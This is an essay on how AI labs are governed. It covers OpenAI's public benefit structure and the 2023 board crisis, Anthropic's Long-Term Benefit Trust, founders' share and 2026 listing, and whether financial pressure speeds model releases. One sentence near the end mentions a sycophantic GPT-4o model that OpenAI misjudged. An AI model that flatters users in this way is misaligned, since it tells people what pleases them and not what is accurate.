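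OpenAI has been a public benefit corporation since October 2025. The directors of such a company must weigh a stated public purpose and the interests of people it affects, as well as shareholders' profits. The OpenAI Foundation, the original nonprofit, appoints the company's directors and can remove them. At the time of the change, the Foundation held about 26% of the shares and Microsoft about 27%. Delaware's attorney general accepted the change on the condition that directors consider only the company's mission, not profits, in safety and security decisions. The Foundation's safety committee can also halt a release. The main weakness is that the two boards had almost the same members when the new structure began, so the Foundation had few directors who could check the company's decisions without having helped make them.

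The Foundation's predecessor also had strong legal powers, but they were not enough in November 2023, when its board dismissed Altman for not being "consistently candid" with it. Investors had no vote on the decision, but nearly all of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and many of them had been about to sell shares at a high price. Without the company's staff and its supply of chips, the board would have had very little left to control. Altman returned after four days, and most of the directors who had removed him soon left (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?*).

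Anthropic, also a public benefit corporation, divides power between its founders and a trust. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the directors and has no financial stake in the company. Under the original plan, described in the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), the Trust would choose one of five directors at first, then two, then three, as time passed or the company raised more money. Raising money therefore strengthened the trustees, whereas in most startups it strengthens the investors.

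The Trust has been slow to use its power. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a LessWrong writer called loops (2026) worked out that the Trust had filled only three of its four board seats by early October. The other three directors included Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, and the chief executive could break a tie. The Trust's directors therefore could not have outvoted the others if the two groups had disagreed, though the Trust could have changed this at any time by filling its empty seat.

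The trustees also choose their own successors, under an agreement that Anthropic has not published. The four trustees are the head of a health charity, the head of a national security think tank, the former central banker Ben Bernanke and a Harvard physicist, and a fifth seat is empty. Mowshowitz thinks the group is suited to good corporate governance but was not chosen to judge whether an AI model is safe. He also reads the filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule the Trust.

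The seven founders' power comes from a single share, created for the stock market listing, which they hold jointly. According to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, the share carries 50.1% of the votes on most matters, including the election of directors the Trust does not choose, however many other shares Anthropic issues. If most of the founders cannot agree, its votes split in the same proportions as the public's. The share disappears once the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. Amazon and Google mainly hold non-voting shares.

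This arrangement stops large investors from forcing Anthropic to release a model. They still have some power over the company, because it could hardly operate without their chips. The arrangement also leaves the public relying on the judgement of seven people whom nobody outside the company elected.

Elsewhere, one founder is usually in charge. Mark Zuckerberg controls a majority of the votes at Meta, and Elon Musk controls SpaceX, which now owns xAI. At Thinking Machines, Murati's board vote reportedly outweighs those of all the other directors combined. The two founders in the dentist example would also control their company, at least until they needed a large investment.

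### What a stock market listing changes

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. It sold them at $83 each, above its proposed range, and raised more than $81.3 billion, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, with valuation near $1.5 trillion* (2026). This was the largest initial public offering in history, and CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reported that the price then rose. At its recent rate of losses, OpenAI would lose a quarter of that sum in less than six months.

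Public shareholders get almost no say, and the prospectus warns that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter" put to a vote. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that the founders' votes were meant to protect them from outside pressure. Lichtenberg cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 15 of the 31 technology companies that listed in the United States in 2025 had a similar arrangement, with more than one class of shares. Since 1980, technology companies with multiple share classes have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years. This does not show that founders' control improves a company, because investors probably accept it only from companies they especially want to own.

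Shareholders without votes can still push the share price down by selling. A lower price would make it harder for Anthropic to keep its staff, whom it pays partly in shares. Investors can also now judge from each quarter's results whether the company grew fast enough. A listed lab may have to explain a delay to everybody on the same day, while a private one can explain it in confidence to a few large investors.

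The listing has also forced Anthropic to disclose more, because investors can sue a company that hides an important risk. In the November amendment, Anthropic warned that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI", according to Rijo. In August it had judged that AI had less than doubled the speed of its research. Without the listing, outsiders probably would not have learned of that change, though employees might have.

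Under Delaware law, shareholders in a listed public benefit corporation can also sue over its public purpose if together they own $2 million worth of shares, about 24,000 at Anthropic's offer price. People who own no shares cannot sue on these grounds, even if a model has harmed them.

### Whether money drives release

A fixed computing bill puts real pressure on a lab to sell its newest model quickly when the lab might run out of money, or when it needs good sales figures to persuade investors to lend or invest more. The bill itself does not make waiting more expensive. Anthropic's bill for the coming year, for example, comes to about $194 million a day, which it owes whether it releases a model today or next month. A lab that waits loses the extra sales the new model would have brought.

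By this reasoning, Anthropic had more freedom to wait in 2026 than OpenAI. Even with no revenue, its $131 billion would have covered about a year and a half of computing bills, though not salaries and other costs. OpenAI was losing more than $10 billion a quarter and had to keep its investors confident.

Anthropic gave up sales by restricting Mythos Preview in April, though it is hard to tell how many. Its revenue grew by 144% that quarter, while most customers could not buy its best model. It had other popular models to sell, and serving Mythos to everyone would have used chips that were already scarce. The decision shows that a rich lab can afford to wait, but it is weaker evidence of what the lab would do if waiting threatened its survival.

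OpenAI is a better test because it lost $10.9 billion in the same quarter that it paused some training and took 27 days to release Astra after the first cyber warning. Assuming Astra would have raised OpenAI's revenue by a tenth from the first day, the 27 days cost about $290 million in sales, less than 3% of the quarter's loss. Even a lab in OpenAI's position can afford a month's delay, although executives may worry more that customers will try a rival's model in the meantime and never return.

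Pressure to sell is easier to document in decisions about the product. OpenAI set its staff a target for daily users in October 2025, and in February 2026 it began showing advertisements in ChatGPT, which Altman had once called a "last resort". Landymore reports that by August the advertisements were on course to earn $1 billion a year, only about 2% of the annualised revenue that OpenAI reported in October. The company had given up a principle for a small share of its income, presumably because it expected that share to grow. Neither case shows that OpenAI released a model before it was safe. But advertising gives a company another reason to want people to spend more time with its chatbot, and OpenAI misjudged the sycophantic GPT-4o by relying on that measure.

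Google DeepMind released four models in seven weeks in autumn 2026, even though its parent could pay for its research without selling access to any models. Something other than a shortage of cash must have set that pace, most likely competition for users and Google's wish to protect its search business. OpenAI therefore might not slow down much if it became as rich as Google.

Money may influence internal deployment more than release. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as a plan to use AI to improve AI, and a warning that the company will lose to its rivals if it doesn't. An investor who believes this has more reason to want the newest model in use inside the lab quickly than to push for an early launch. Anthropic's 14-day wait, announced 11 days after its shares began trading, therefore briefly delays the internal use that its shareholders have paid for.
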